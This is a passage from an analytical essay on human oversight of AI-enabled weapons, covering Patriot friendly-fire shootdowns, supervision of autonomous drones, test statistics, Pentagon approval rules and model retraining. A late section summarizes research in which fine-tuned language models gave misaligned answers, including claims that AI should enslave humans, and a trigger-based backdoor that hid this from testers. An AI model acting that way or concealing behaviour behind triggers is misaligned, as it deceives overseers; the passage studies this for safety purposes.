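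The Royal Air Force's inquiry found that most of the checks that could have saved the Tornado had failed before that minute began. The computer's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world rather than just those Iraq was known to have, and were so broad that a descending jet met them. The Tornado's transponder had a fault, probably in its power supply, that the cockpit instruments did not show. All coalition aircraft also used a simpler, unencrypted identification mode, but the battery had not loaded the codes for it. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew contacted headquarters through a neighbouring battery's radio and could not see the wider airspace.

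The Army had trained the crew to react quickly and trust the system, and had given them little practice at spotting false alarms. The inquiry thought that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed, but waiting would have seemed reckless to people who believed a missile was about to hit them.

According to Aerospace Daily & Defense Report, US Central Command blamed the faulty transponder and said the crew had fired in perceived self-defence, in line with existing procedures and rules of engagement. The British inquiry agreed that the crew had followed the rules, but found that the rules themselves were among the causes. The British account is more useful for preventing another such accident, because the other checks exist to catch the occasional broken transponder.

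It is not entirely clear whether the crew approved this shot or failed to veto it. The Ministry of Defence writes that the crew launched the missile, while Hawley treats both shootdowns as failures of automatic operation. The distinction may have mattered little that night, because the crew believed what the screen showed and had almost nothing to check it against.

Commanders then wanted a second look before any launch, so they told batteries to keep their launchers on standby. A battery in automatic mode could not fire until somebody returned a launcher to ready, which in effect restored an approval step. Later in the invasion, radar interference produced a false track that the system reported as a ballistic missile. The tactical director at battalion headquarters gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only to prepare. Because the batteries were still in automatic mode,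 the first available launcher fired. The interceptor's seeker searched for a ballistic missile but detected a US Navy F/A-18, and the interceptor destroyed the aircraft.

The director had authorised a shot without meaning to. Patriot's operators can abort a missile in flight, and an Army board later recommended a reprimand for failing to do so, because it judged that there had been enough evidence to abort. Hawley calls this judgement hindsight. To use the veto, the director would have had to realise, while the missile was flying, that the order had caused a launch and that the track was false.

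A task force of the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, pointed to the number of friendly aircraft. Coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties during the campaign, while Patriot engaged nine enemy missiles. Patriot shot down two friendly aircraft, or about one per 20,000 sorties, but those two made up nearly a fifth of the 11 engagements Hawley counts. When real targets are so rare, even a tiny error rate per aircraft can make a large share of the shots wrong.

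The task force found that the main identification system had performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises. It also judged that Patriot's largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks but not the conditions it was operating in, and recommended giving operators more control. The commander-in-chief of the Royal Air Force's Strike Command, which reviewed the British inquiry, recommended checking every aircraft's transponder after take-off and adding a cockpit warning for every way the transponder could fail.

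The US Air Force, which had operational control of the Patriot units, made the most drastic change. After the second shootdown, it barred them from firing without specific permission, even in self-defence. This protected friendly aircraft, but a ballistic missile often arrives too soon for anyone to ask permission, so in Hawley's view the decision took Patriot out of combat. Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles for Patriot to stop, so nobody learned how much the restriction would have weakened missile defence. Similar restrictions still applied in 2017.

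The Army added oversight to its firing decisions and taught crews to question the computer's classifications. But Hawley reports that the Army did not lengthen training much, that operators still moved on before they became proficient, and that similar mistakes still occurred in tests, especially when events did not go as planned. He does not oppose automatic operation, and he thinks a large salvo of ballistic missiles could overwhelm operators who insisted on handling each engagement themselves.

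### Robots that request help

Software can take over some of the monitoring. In *ARMADA*, Yu, Lv and colleagues (2025) built a system in which robot arms work unwatched and call for a person when an attempt seems to be failing. They tested it on four chores: pouring marbles into a bowl, hanging a mug on a holder, putting a mango in a drawer and folding a towel. For each chore, people first recorded 50 demonstrations by remote control. A failure detector compares the robot's attempt so far with the demonstrations and raises an alarm if even the closest one differs too much. The request then joins a queue, and the next free operator takes over the robot.

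The researchers added the operators' corrections to the training data and trained the model further. After two rounds of this fine-tuning, ARMADA's rate of human intervention had fallen by 23.3 percentage points, compared with 8.8 points for Sirius, an earlier method that needs a person watching full time. ARMADA's rate started higher and so had further to fall, but the improvement is still substantial.

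The detector averaged nearly 95% accuracy across the four chores, measured as the mean of the share of failures it caught and the share of successes it left alone. But in a separate comparison on the mug task, it caught only 78% of failures, and no one was called for the rest. It also raised some alarms late. The operators could pick up a fallen mug and let the robot try again, but an army can't undo a strike. And because the detector looks for departures from the demonstrations, a similar one on a drone would probably miss a smoothly executed attack on the wrong target, such as a combine harvester.

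Fewer interventions also give an army a reason to employ fewer supervisors. If fine-tuning lets each drone run alone for 19 minutes instead of nine, the fan-out rises to 20 and the fleet needs only ten people. When the enemy jams satellite navigation, the last drone in each supervisor's queue waits 19 minutes. The army could keep all 20 supervisors and treat the spare time as a reserve, but they would look idle on most days, and somebody would eventually propose cutting them.

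Hawley thinks the remaining supervisors would be less ready. He reports considerable evidence that people who have stopped controlling a system directly are slower to detect a problem and slower to take charge of it. After the shootdowns, Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defence centre, asked how to establish vigilance in a job of "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Supervisors with less practice may also face harder problems. In the ARMADA study, the failures that remained after fine-tuning arose mainly because the robot misjudged how the mug was turned or how deep its grip was, and human corrections did not fully fix these errors.

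Evidence from Cummings and Mitchell complicates this. Problems that operators had failed to notice accounted for 63% of waiting time when workload was low and 72% when it was high, so being busy did not keep people alert. But each session lasted only 30 minutes, too short for real boredom to set in. Readiness probably suffers when workload is very low or very high, which would favour giving supervisors a moderate amount of work. An army could have them fly some missions by hand, or slip staged faults into quiet shifts. Hawley warns, however, that simulator training is weakest for extreme situations, where skilled intervention matters most.

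Making interventions rarer could still improve safety. Suppose the drones make 60 mistakes an hour and supervisors miss 10% of them, so six get through. Fine-tuning cuts the mistakes to ten an hour, but the supervisors, now out of practice, miss half of them, so five get through. The supervised system is still slightly safer than before, but nearly all the benefit of fine-tuning has gone. Yu and colleagues measured how the robots improved but not how the operators' skills changed, so their study can't show whether a real fleet would be safer overall.

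### When the radio link fails

A veto needs a working command link. If the enemy jams that link, commands cannot reach the drones, and they go from on the loop to out of the loop without anyone having decided that they should. Under action approval, the same jamming would leave the drones unable to attack.

Links also fail partially. If jamming lets through one command in five and the supervisor has time for five attempts, the chance that none arrives is

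$$(1 - 0.2)^5 \approx 0.33$$

and a third of vetoes fail. Video may keep arriving after commands have stopped getting through, in which case the supervisor watches a strike without being able to stop it. Or commands may get through while the video is frozen, which leaves a supervisor with the power to stop a strike and no good way of telling whether to use it. The Tornado's attackers were in a similar position, since they controlled their own launcher but lacked the wider picture. A mere delay also uses up the window. If signals take two seconds each way, the supervisor loses four of the 30 seconds.

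Armies can't yet assume they will have a reliable link. *Software-Defined Defence* (Sofia, Mendez and colleagues, 2026), a white paper from the German research institute fortiss, proposes pilot projects on jamming-resistant connections for 2026 and 2027, with validation under realistic operational conditions only in 2029 and 2030.

The army therefore has to choose beforehand what its drones do when the link drops. It can let them continue, as with weapons designed to work without a link, and accept that the enemy can remove the veto by jamming. Or it can let a drone attack only while it receives a regular signal from its supervisor's station, and have it break off when the signal stops. This stops a drone from attacking when a lost link prevents a veto, but an enemy with a good jammer could then halt the whole attack. The signal would also prove only that a command could get through, since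 it would continue even while the supervisor was busy with the other nine drones.

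## Approving a learned skill before it is used

When a drone loses its link and keeps flying, it attacks with whatever skill it had at take-off. Someone approved that skill beforehand, and if nobody can reach the drone, that approval was the last human decision about what it would treat as a tank. Approval also matters while the link works, because a supervisor with 30 seconds to veto a strike depends on the model being right nearly every time.

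### What the official signs

An official who approves version 7 of the invented army's model is predicting that the model's errors will stay below some acceptable rate wherever the army sends the drones. The evidence is a sample of test cases on which the model did well.

Written rules are easier for an official to assess than a learned skill. If a programmer had told the drones to flag any warm object more than six metres long, a reviewer could read that rule, notice that it covers buses, and reject it without running a test. A reviewer can still miss faults in written rules. Engineers had written out Patriot's criteria for recognising an anti-radiation missile, and a descending Tornado jet still met them, but the inquiry could afterwards identify the criteria that were too broad.

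*Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (Lugo and Davis, 2026) compares two hypothetical Pentagon programs. One plans fuel-efficient flights. Its users can check a route against the weather and the aircraft's fuel and weight, because they can see the program's logic and the same inputs always produce the same route. The other learns to recommend targets from images, radar and intercepted signals. Its users have to judge recommendations that are only probably right and notice when the system is operating outside the conditions it can handle.

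Reviewers can read and check rules written as code, whether a person or an AI wrote them. Since September 2026, Pentagon developers have had to review AI-generated code for logical errors and subtle bugs before adding it to a program, and a human must approve AI-generated changes to safety-critical functions, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. Researchers have begun to work out what some groups of a trained model's parameters do, but nobody can yet certify a model by reading its parameters, so the official approving a learned skill has to rely on tests.

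### How many tests it takes

Let $p$ be the chance that the model gets a case wrong. If the cases are independent, the chance that it gets through $n$ of them without an error is

$$(1-p)^n$$

Testers conventionally rule out any value of $p$ that would make a flawless result less than 5% likely. The largest value they can't rule out is

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

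To show that a model makes fewer than one error in 10,000 cases, testers need about 30,000 cases without an error. They need about 47,000 cases if the model makes one error and about 63,000 if it makes two. A developer who repairs the model after an error has made a new model, so strictly speaking the count starts again.

The invented army's fleet produces 30,000 flags in 25 hours. A model that is wrong once in 10,000 flags would produce about 40 wrong ones in the 14 days before the developer replaces it. To show that it should expect fewer than one wrong flag in that time, the army would need to run 1.2 million tests without an error.

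It is easy to overstate $n$. A drone's camera running at 30 frames a second records 30,000 frames in about 17 minutes, but if they all show the same five tanks, $n$ is closer to five. A simulator can supply millions of distinct cases, but the bound then applies to the model's errors in simulation, and somebody still has to show that the simulator resembles the valley.

The best-known use of this arithmetic is in *Driving to Safety* (2016), where Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, calculated how far self-driving cars would have to drive to show that they kill no more people than human drivers do. Americans were then dying in crashes at a rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles driven. Dividing three by that rate gives 275 million miles without a death, which would take 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour about 12.5 years. Measuring the death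 rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles.

In 2016 those distances seemed unattainable. By September 2025, Waymo had reported 127 million driverless miles, and at its pace then it would pass 275 million around the end of 2026. The evidence on injuries is already much stronger, because injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths and the same rule requires only 3.9 million miles. Waymo reports roughly 80% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had on the same roads. However, Waymo made this comparison itself, and the miles come from a few mostly warm cities and many versions of the software. The rule for deaths also assumes no failures. People have died in crashes involving Waymo cars, though other drivers appear to have caused them, and somebody has to decide whether those deaths count as failures.

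An army can't easily follow Waymo's example. Waymo collected most of its evidence by putting cars on public roads, where a crash is hard to overlook. An army that fielded its drones to learn their error rate would have to count mistaken strikes, and after many strikes nobody checks what the target was.

### When the battlefield differs from the test

The $3/n$ bound holds for the mixture of cases in the test. If $w_k$ is the share of cases in condition $k$, such as fog, and $p_k$ is the model's error rate in that condition, the overall error rate is

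$$p = \sum_k w_k p_k$$

Suppose the model passes all 30,000 tests, and 1% of them show fog. Those 300 foggy cases give a bound for fog of 3/300, or one error in a hundred. In a foggy week the fleet could produce 12 wrong flags an hour, which would still be consistent with the test results. If no test image shows snow, the tests give no bound for snow.

A change in the ratio of tanks to tractors can be enough to invalidate an approval. Suppose a model flags 90% of the tanks it sees and 1% of the tractors. In a test with 1,000 of each, it flags 900 tanks and 10 tractors, so about 1% of its flags are wrong. The army then sends drones using the model over farmland with 10 tanks and 1,000 tractors. They flag nine tanks and ten tractors, so more than half of the flags are wrong. The model distinguishes tanks from tractors as well as it did in the test, but an official who approved it because 99%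 of its flags were right can't rely on that figure over the farmland.

In 2021, Major General Daniel Simpson described how distribution shift had affected an experimental US Air Force program for recognising targets, Defense One reported. Developers had trained the program on data from a sensor that viewed a single missile at a slant. When it received data from a different sensor, looking almost straight down at several missiles, it was right perhaps 25% of the time, but its confidence scores suggested that it was right 90% of the time. An operator who trusted those scores would have had no warning that the program was unreliable under the new conditions.

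That is one general's account, without published data, but controlled experiments have found a similar problem. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Benjamin Recht and colleagues rebuilt the test set of ImageNet, a well-known collection of labelled photographs, following the original method as closely as they could. Models that had done well on the old test lost 11 to 14 percentage points of accuracy on the new one, even though they had not been moved to another country or season. The models' ranking stayed much the same, so such a test may still help an army choose between two suppliers, but an official cannot rely on it to promise a particular error rate.

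An enemy, unlike fog, looks for a model's weaknesses. In the formula, the enemy can change the weights $w_k$ and will try to put as much weight as possible on the condition where $p_k$ is highest. In *Four Battlegrounds* (2023), Paul Scharre describes a robot that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, had trained to detect people. For six days, engineers improved its software while US Marines walked around in front of it. Then the engineers asked eight Marines to approach the robot undetected. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box, and one dressed as a fir tree. The robot detected none of the eight.

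Extra recordings of Marines walking would not have exposed this, no matter how many there were. Testers have to try to fool the model themselves, and if they fail, they have shown only that they could not fool it in the time they had. If one of the army's drones crashes behind enemy lines with its model intact, enemy engineers can test camouflage against it for as long as they like. Because the model is frozen, whatever fools the captured drone will also fool the others.

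### Senior review in the United States

The 2023 text of Directive 3000.09, which the White House has ordered the Pentagon to update, requires three senior Department of Defense officials to approve an autonomous weapon twice. Before formal development, the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff examine the design. They verify, among other things, that it allows for human judgement over the use of force and accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets, and that the developer has a plan for realistic tests.

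Before fielding, the under secretary for acquisition replaces the research chief, and the officials verify that trained operators can understand the controls, that testers have assessed the weapon's reliability against possible enemy actions, and that a monitoring scheme will detect changes in the weapon's surroundings, data and use. Such monitoring is a sensible answer to distribution shift, provided that somebody acts on the findings.

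None of the criteria specifies an error rate. The tests must give "sufficient confidence", and failures must fall to a level that is acceptable given the mission. That need not be the lowest possible level, since a weapon could avoid hitting any wrong target by never firing. A single rate would hardly suit both a jammer and a missile, but without one, the reviewers must decide for each weapon what rate is acceptable and how many tests would demonstrate it.

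Four kinds of weapon do not need the senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which they are meant to work autonomously;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, or vehicles and ships with people aboard, by engaging objects such as incoming missiles in attacks that are very fast or very large;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels against objects;
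- autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against objects.

These weapons still have to go through testing and legal review. The second exemption would probably cover a new weapon like Patriot. It exists for a good reason, because a base under missile attack may have only seconds to respond. But Patriot's crews were also defending against missiles when they shot down two allied aircraft.

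The exemption for semi-autonomous weapons matters more for learned skills, because the invented army's drones qualify for it as soon as operators select every target. A weapon needs the review if it selects targets without an operator, whether or not it uses a learned skill. If an operator makes the selection, even with only 30 seconds per alert, the three officials do not have to review the model.

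The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need, at the request of any official who would otherwise conduct it. Directive 3000.09 doesn't define urgent need or set an expiration date for waivers. A waiver is easy to defend when soldiers are dying from a threat that existing weapons can't stop, but it would be easier to defend if it expired after, say, 90 days unless the reviewers had completed their review.

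Outsiders cannot tell how strict the review is. In March 2019, more than six years after the first version of the policy, a Pentagon spokesperson said that no weapon had been required to undergo the review. After the 2023 revision, the department stopped saying whether any had, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews*. A yearly count of approvals, refusals and waivers would reveal much less than details of a weapon's weaknesses, which are understandably kept secret.

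### The test manual and the people who apply it

The Department of Defense's *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024), a manual for AI-enabled and autonomous systems, gives testers more detailed instructions. They must keep an independent set of test cases that the developer never sees, so that nobody can tune the model to pass them. The set must include cases unlike the training data. Testers must also try to deceive the model and poison its data, and find out whether users can recognise unexpected behaviour and react to it.

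The manual mainly covers models that learn from labelled examples, like the drones' tank recogniser. It does not apply to reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) or generative AI. The Department of Defense says it will add both when test procedures mature. The manual would therefore not cover an evasive flying skill that a drone had learned by trial and error in a simulator. Directive 3000.09 would still impose a general duty to test such a weapon, but testers would have no guidance from this manual on how to do it.

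Whether anyone follows such instructions depends partly on staff. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, published a survey of officials on ten military AI projects. Three of the ten did not know whether their system would be monitored continuously after deployment, and four said their project's requirements did not align with the Pentagon's principles for responsible AI, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The division that teaches those principles had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February. The survey covered a small sample of more than 300 projects, and some of those surveyed were at an early stage. Still, officials don't know how long an approval will stay valid if they don't know whether anyone will monitor the system.

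The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft defence bill would write the senior review into law and make the Pentagon's operational test office responsible for checking that the weapons work against adaptive adversaries. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) points out that the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds. On 30 September, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered a new acquisition process for autonomous systems that emphasises rapid testing and fielding, according to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. Rapid tests can still be good. A computer can probably run 30,000 stored images through a model in an hour, but people are needed for the slower work of collecting images that resemble the next battlefield and establishing what each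 one shows.

### A missing checkpoint for human oversight

The Pentagon buys most of its custom software through the Software Acquisition Pathway, which has a planning phase followed by an execution phase of repeated building, testing and release. To look for a different weakness, Lugo and Davis took their imaginary targeting program through the planning phase. They checked whether the official guidance specified what the program's managers should write down, who was responsible, and what would trigger a decision. They rated the guidance on each of five concerns as explicit, partial or absent.

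Testing was rated explicit, largely because of supplementary guidance on AI. The other four, including human oversight, were rated partial. The Pentagon has published many principles on human oversight, but Lugo and Davis found no fixed mechanism in the pathway's main instruction for verifying, before the execution phase, that the software technically allows people to exercise that oversight. No rule requires managers to write an oversight plan, though they may well write one anyway, depending on the office.

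The study is limited because both programs were invented, one analyst did all the rating, and nobody looked at what real program offices do. Lugo and Davis's list of documents governing the program also omits Directive 3000.09, which requires the designers of any autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon to provide for human judgement and understandable controls. So the rules are probably somewhat better than the study suggests.

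The Directive doesn't supply the missing checkpoint, though. The imaginary program recommends targets to a human who makes the final decision. As part of a semi-autonomous weapon, it would be exempt from senior review, and as a stand-alone planning tool, it might not count as a weapon system at all. Either way, its makers could reach the execution phase without showing anyone that the human has the time, information and controls to actually decide. A fixed review at that point would take little work compared with redesigning the screen after the software is in use.

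### Legal review of new weapons

Most countries have also promised to check whether a new weapon is lawful. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". As far as outsiders can tell, only a minority of the Protocol's more than 170 parties routinely carry out such reviews, and none has to publish the results. The United States never ratified the Protocol but has reviewed its weapons since 1974 under its own rules. The Department of Defense requires a preliminary legal review before the senior officials approve an autonomous weapon's development, and a completed review before they approve its fielding. It also requires legal reviews when a service modifies an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon.

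The lawyers ask, among other things, whether the weapon causes needless suffering and whether soldiers can direct it at a specific military target. For a rifle bullet, they can largely answer from its design and a few firings. For a drone that recognises tanks by itself, the answer to the second question depends on how often it mistakes tractors for tanks in the places where the army expects to use it. The lawyers have to get that figure from the testers, so a legal review of a learned skill can't be more certain than the tests, and it goes out of date for the same reasons they do. International law also doesn't specify what error rate would make a weapon unlawful.

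A weapon can be found lawful in its expected use and still be used in an unlawful attack. If the drone correctly identifies a tank parked beside a clinic, commanders must still weigh the expected harm to civilians against the military advantage, a judgment that tests of tank recognition don't cover.

These reviews are now under time pressure too. In a memorandum of 28 September 2026 on weapons that shoot down drones, Hegseth called for legal reviews within ten days of receiving the necessary information, and barred the services from repeating a safety review of the same system for the same use unless a material change creates new risk, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. Ten days may be plenty if the necessary information includes good test results. The ban on repeat reviews avoids waste, but it depends heavily on somebody noticing that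 a change is material. Moving a system from a desert base to one beside a civilian airport, for example, could create new risks that are easy to miss because the machine itself hasn't changed.

The memorandum also affects the freedom to refuse. An official who rejects a request to use such a weapon must send written reasons to a joint task force. The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, which carries the department's announcement, mentions no such duty for approving a request. Hegseth has a point that delay leads to deaths when enemy drones are attacking a base. Requiring written reasons for approvals too would keep the pressure for speed without making approval easier than refusal.

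### Careful approval once or hurried approval each time

A tester has most of what the reviewers in the invented army lack. Testing happens away from combat, so the tester can spend ten minutes or an hour on a case. The tester also knows what each image shows, perhaps because a colleague parked the tank there. Refusing a model doesn't leave a platoon under fire, though it delays a programme, which can make an official unpopular.

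Ten reviewers working round the clock for 14 days put in 3,360 hours, or 30 seconds for each of the fleet's 403,200 flags. In the same number of hours, testers could examine 20,160 cases for ten minutes each. Suppose that 1% of the flags, or 4,032, are combine harvesters that the model misidentifies as tanks when they appear in a certain view. Reviewers who catch 80% of these false flags approve about 800 strikes on farm machinery. If harvesters are as common in the tests, testers see the mistake about 200 times, notice the pattern, and refuse to approve the model until the developer fixes the mistake.

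If the testers had worked in a desert and never photographed a harvester, they would have approved the model, and under skill approval alone the drones would have attacked all 4,032 times. Reviewers checking each attack, even careless ones who caught only 20% of the mistakes, would have prevented about 800 of them, and someone would probably have questioned why so many tanks were being reported in wheat fields. Skill approval works better for mistakes that testers can foresee and reproduce, but approving each action, even hurriedly, offers some protection against mistakes that nobody foresaw.

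Most armies would want both, but they need not split the hours evenly. The first few thousand test cases reveal the common mistakes, and the next few thousand reveal fewer new ones. Testers could examine the reviewers along with the machine. Before the war with Iran, a trial of Maven that mixed outdated entries with current ones might have shown that neither the software nor its users could be relied on to catch the outdated ones.

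The army could then save its reviewers for attacks near civilians and for objects unlike anything in the tests, where the approval has the least evidence behind it. Sending unfamiliar objects to reviewers requires software that can detect them, and the Air Force's missile program reported 90% confidence when it should have flagged the case for human review.

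## When an approved system keeps changing

When an official approves version 7 of the invented army's model, the test results describe one set of parameters. Fourteen days later the developer delivers version 8, which has learned from two more weeks of images. The drones and the operators' screens look the same, and the unit still calls the software "the tank recogniser". Somebody has to decide whether the approval of version 7 also covers version 8.

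### Deciding whether it is still the same system

The strictest method is to compare the files. Engineers can compute a short code, called a hash, from all of a model's parameters, and changing even one parameter will almost certainly change the hash. An army that ties its approval to a hash can check within seconds whether a drone carries the approved model. But this rule voids the approval even if a change is too small to affect a single flag. The rule can also be too lenient. If the army moves its drones from farmland to a container port, the hash of version 7 stays the same, so the approval stands even though the tests never covered ports.

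The army could compare behaviour instead, and treat version 8 as the same system if it passes the tests that version 7 passed. This is closer to what officials care about, but two models can pass the same tests and still behave differently in situations the tests don't cover.

The army could instead trust the process and extend its approval to any model the same developer makes by the same method. Armies do roughly this with rifles, which factories try to make identical, but a developer retrains a model to make it different.

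Comparing behaviour is probably the best of these methods, provided the army also records the hash so it knows which model it tested. The army still has to choose which version to compare each release with. Suppose testers accept a new version if its share of wrong flags is at most 0.1 percentage points higher than its predecessor's. With 26 releases a year, the share could rise in one year from 1% to 3.6%, and the fleet's wrong flags from 12 an hour to 43, without anyone having accepted a large change. Comparing every release with version 7 would prevent this.

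### How retraining can damage an old skill

Suppose the developer retrains version 7 to recognise tanks under a new kind of camouflage net. Training shifts the parameters to reduce $L_{\text{new}}$, the error on images of the nets. The same parameters also produce the scores for harvesters, buses and tanks in fog. After one small training step of size $\eta$, the error on those older images changes by approximately

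$$\Delta L_{\text{old}} \approx -\eta \, \nabla L_{\text{old}} \cdot \nabla L_{\text{new}}$$

If the two gradients point in broadly the same direction, learning about nets also improves the older skill. If they point in opposing directions, their dot product is negative, and each step that helps with nets makes the model worse at the older skill. The training program can't correct for this without older images to measure the damage on.

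Researchers call severe cases catastrophic forgetting. In 1989, Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen taught a small network to add one to other numbers and then trained it to add two, after which it got nearly all of the earlier sums wrong. Developers usually guard against this by mixing old images in with the new ones. This works well for conditions the developer kept images of, but it can't protect a skill that version 7 happened to have but nobody recorded.

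Idan Shenfeld, Jyothish Pari and Pulkit Agrawal measured such losses in *RL's Razor* (2025). They retrained language models on new tasks such as maths problems, and a robot-control model on picking up objects, then tested abilities that the retraining had not targeted. Among models that did equally well on the new task, those that had learned by imitating examples had lost more of their earlier abilities than those that had learned by trial and error. The loss was closely correlated with how much retraining had changed a model's outputs on the new task. An army could use the size of this change as a warning sign, because testers can measure it without having a test for every old skill. A large change would justify longer tests, though it would not reveal what had gone wrong.

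Retraining can also cause unwanted behaviour in areas unrelated to the training. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues retrained GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, on 6,000 coding examples whose answers contained undisclosed security flaws. On eight selected questions unrelated to code, about 20% of the retrained model's answers were what the researchers called misaligned, such as claims that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave almost no such answers. The effect disappeared when the requests in the training data included the explanation that the flawed code was for a computer security class.

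The researchers also trained a model to write flawed code only when a request contained a trigger. The model then gave misaligned answers to other questions almost only when the trigger was present, so a tester who didn't know about the trigger would have found little wrong.

This result does not carry over directly to drones. Betley and colleagues chose harmful data on purpose, and a tank recogniser produces only a score, so it can't go wrong in nearly as many ways. But the experiment shows that checking the retrained skill may reveal little about the rest of a model.

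An update that makes a system more accurate overall can still introduce new errors. Suppose version 7 gets 200 of 10,000 test images wrong and version 8 gets 150 wrong. Version 8 may have corrected 100 of the old errors and added 50 new ones. Sijie Yan and colleagues call such new errors "negative flips" in *Positive-Congruent Training* (2021). They can do disproportionate harm because operators learn from experience when they can trust a model. An operator who has never seen version 7 mistake a bus for a tank will quickly approve its identification of a long vehicle as a tank, and that habit becomes dangerous if version 8 does mistake buses for tanks.

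### Fifteen days of tests for a fourteen-day version

Suppose the army tests version 8 from scratch by flying a drone past a real vehicle in realistic conditions, and its test range can run 2,000 of these trials a day. The 30,000 flawless trials needed to support a claim of fewer than one error in 10,000 would take 15 days. A new version arrives every 14 days, so version 9 would arrive the day before the testers finished with version 8.

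The range could easily make up the missing day by speeding up to about 2,150 trials a day, or by stopping after 28,000 trials and claiming fewer than 1.1 errors in 10,000. But the results would still arrive just as the developer replaced the version they describe, which is harder to fix. If the army waits for the results, its drones will always fly a model that is two weeks out of date. If it allows only four days of tests, version 8 can serve for ten days, but 8,000 trials without an error rule out only error rates above about one in 2,700. At that rate, about 108 of the fleet's 288,000 flags in those ten days would be wrong. A single error during the full tests would extend them to nearly 24 days.

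Simulation is much faster, and the army can estimate how far to trust it. If $p_{\text{sim}}$ is the error rate in simulation, and $d$ is the share of cases in which the model would give a different answer to the real scene than to its simulated copy, then

$$p_{\text{real}} \leq p_{\text{sim}} + d$$

To estimate $d$, testers have to compare simulated scenes with real ones. If 1,000 comparisons show no disagreement, $d$ could still be as high as 0.3%, or 30 cases in 10,000, however many millions of simulated cases the model has passed. Showing that $d$ is below one in 10,000 takes 30,000 real trials, the number the army was trying to avoid. These figures assume the worst case, since not every disagreement is an error. The army could also reuse the comparison it made for version 7, but version 8 may depend on details the simulator renders poorly, such as dust on a windscreen.

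Simulation is still a cheap way to find faults, even though it can't reliably show that a system has none. The Pentagon may be using it too little. MeriTalk's *GAO Flags Gaps in DOD Testing Policies* describes a Government Accountability Office (GAO) review of the department's test rules. For the two acquisition routes that account for most weapons spending, the rules largely left out practices that leading companies use, such as repeated rounds of testing and digital twins (virtual copies of a product).

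The army could instead test only what changed. Programmers do this with ordinary code, where they can trace which parts of a program use a function they have rewritten. If the developer repairs the navigation code and leaves the recogniser alone, testers can concentrate on navigation and on the connection between the two. Nobody can isolate a change this way inside a trained model, because the parameters that changed for camouflage nets also affect the scores for buses.

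A better shortcut is to run versions 7 and 8 on footage from the past fortnight and have people examine only the objects on which they disagree. If there are 4,032 such objects and each takes ten minutes to examine, ten people dividing the work would need about eight and a half working days. This would catch many negative flips but miss any error that the two versions share, and it wouldn't test either version in snow if none fell that fortnight.

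Slower releases would give the testers time. If a new version came out every 28 days and testing took 15, the drones would spend the remaining 13 days flying a fully tested model that was still the latest. But known faults would also stay in service longer. An enemy who found a net that hides tanks from the current version could use it for an extra two weeks. Each release would also combine a month of changes, making it harder to find the cause of a new mistake.

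Some changes don't need to wait. If each drone runs both versions and flags an object only when both would flag it, its only false flags will be ones that version 7 would also have raised. A correction for the harvester mistake could therefore go out within days. This doesn't help against the new nets, because a drone would still ignore every tank that version 7 misses.

The Department of Defense's *Operational and Live Fire Test and Evaluation of Software* (2024), a manual for testers, mostly resolves the conflict in favour of the release schedule. It requires testing to keep pace with development. Testers must check at several stages that a release has not broken earlier capabilities, and confirm that procedures for returning to the previous version work in realistic conditions. But the manual also requires independent operational tests when the data from development are insufficient. This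 could prevent tests from being cut to fit the 14-day cycle, if testers are willing to declare the data insufficient in each cycle.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires after a change

Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 requires further tests of any change made to a weapon after its initial operational tests, to ensure that critical safety features have not deteriorated. The directive does not define those features. A limit on where a drone may fire is clearly one. The ability to distinguish a harvester from a tank prevents at least as much harm, but a programme office could easily fail to classify it as a critical safety feature.

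Testers must also look for new operating states. The Department of Defense defines an operating state as "a variable or vector reflecting the status of the system", and uses a state transition matrix to describe how the system can move from one state to another. Suppose a drone can patrol, track, attack or return. It can go from patrolling to tracking and from tracking to attacking, but not directly from patrolling to attacking. A software release that allowed this direct transition would change the matrix, and the Pentagon's director of operational testing could order new tests of the whole weapon.

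These rules suit software whose modes an engineer has named. Retraining the recogniser usually adds no mode and no transition. Version 8 moves from tracking to attacking through the same transition as version 7, though perhaps for different objects. If "operating state" is read narrowly, the drones could start attacking harvesters without entering a new one. But the definition is broad enough for testers to count the parameters as part of the "vector". Every retraining would then create a new state that needs its own tests, which brings back the problem of the 15 days.

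An autonomous weapon that has passed senior review needs a new one if its algorithms, missions, operating environments, target sets or expected enemy countermeasures "substantially differ" from what the reviewers approved, so that it falls outside the scope of their approval. A move to the container port might count as a new environment. Retraining is harder to judge, because an engineer could truthfully say that versions 7 and 8 use the same algorithm with different parameters, even if the two versions classify thousands of objects differently. The Department of Defense does not specify how much difference is substantial.

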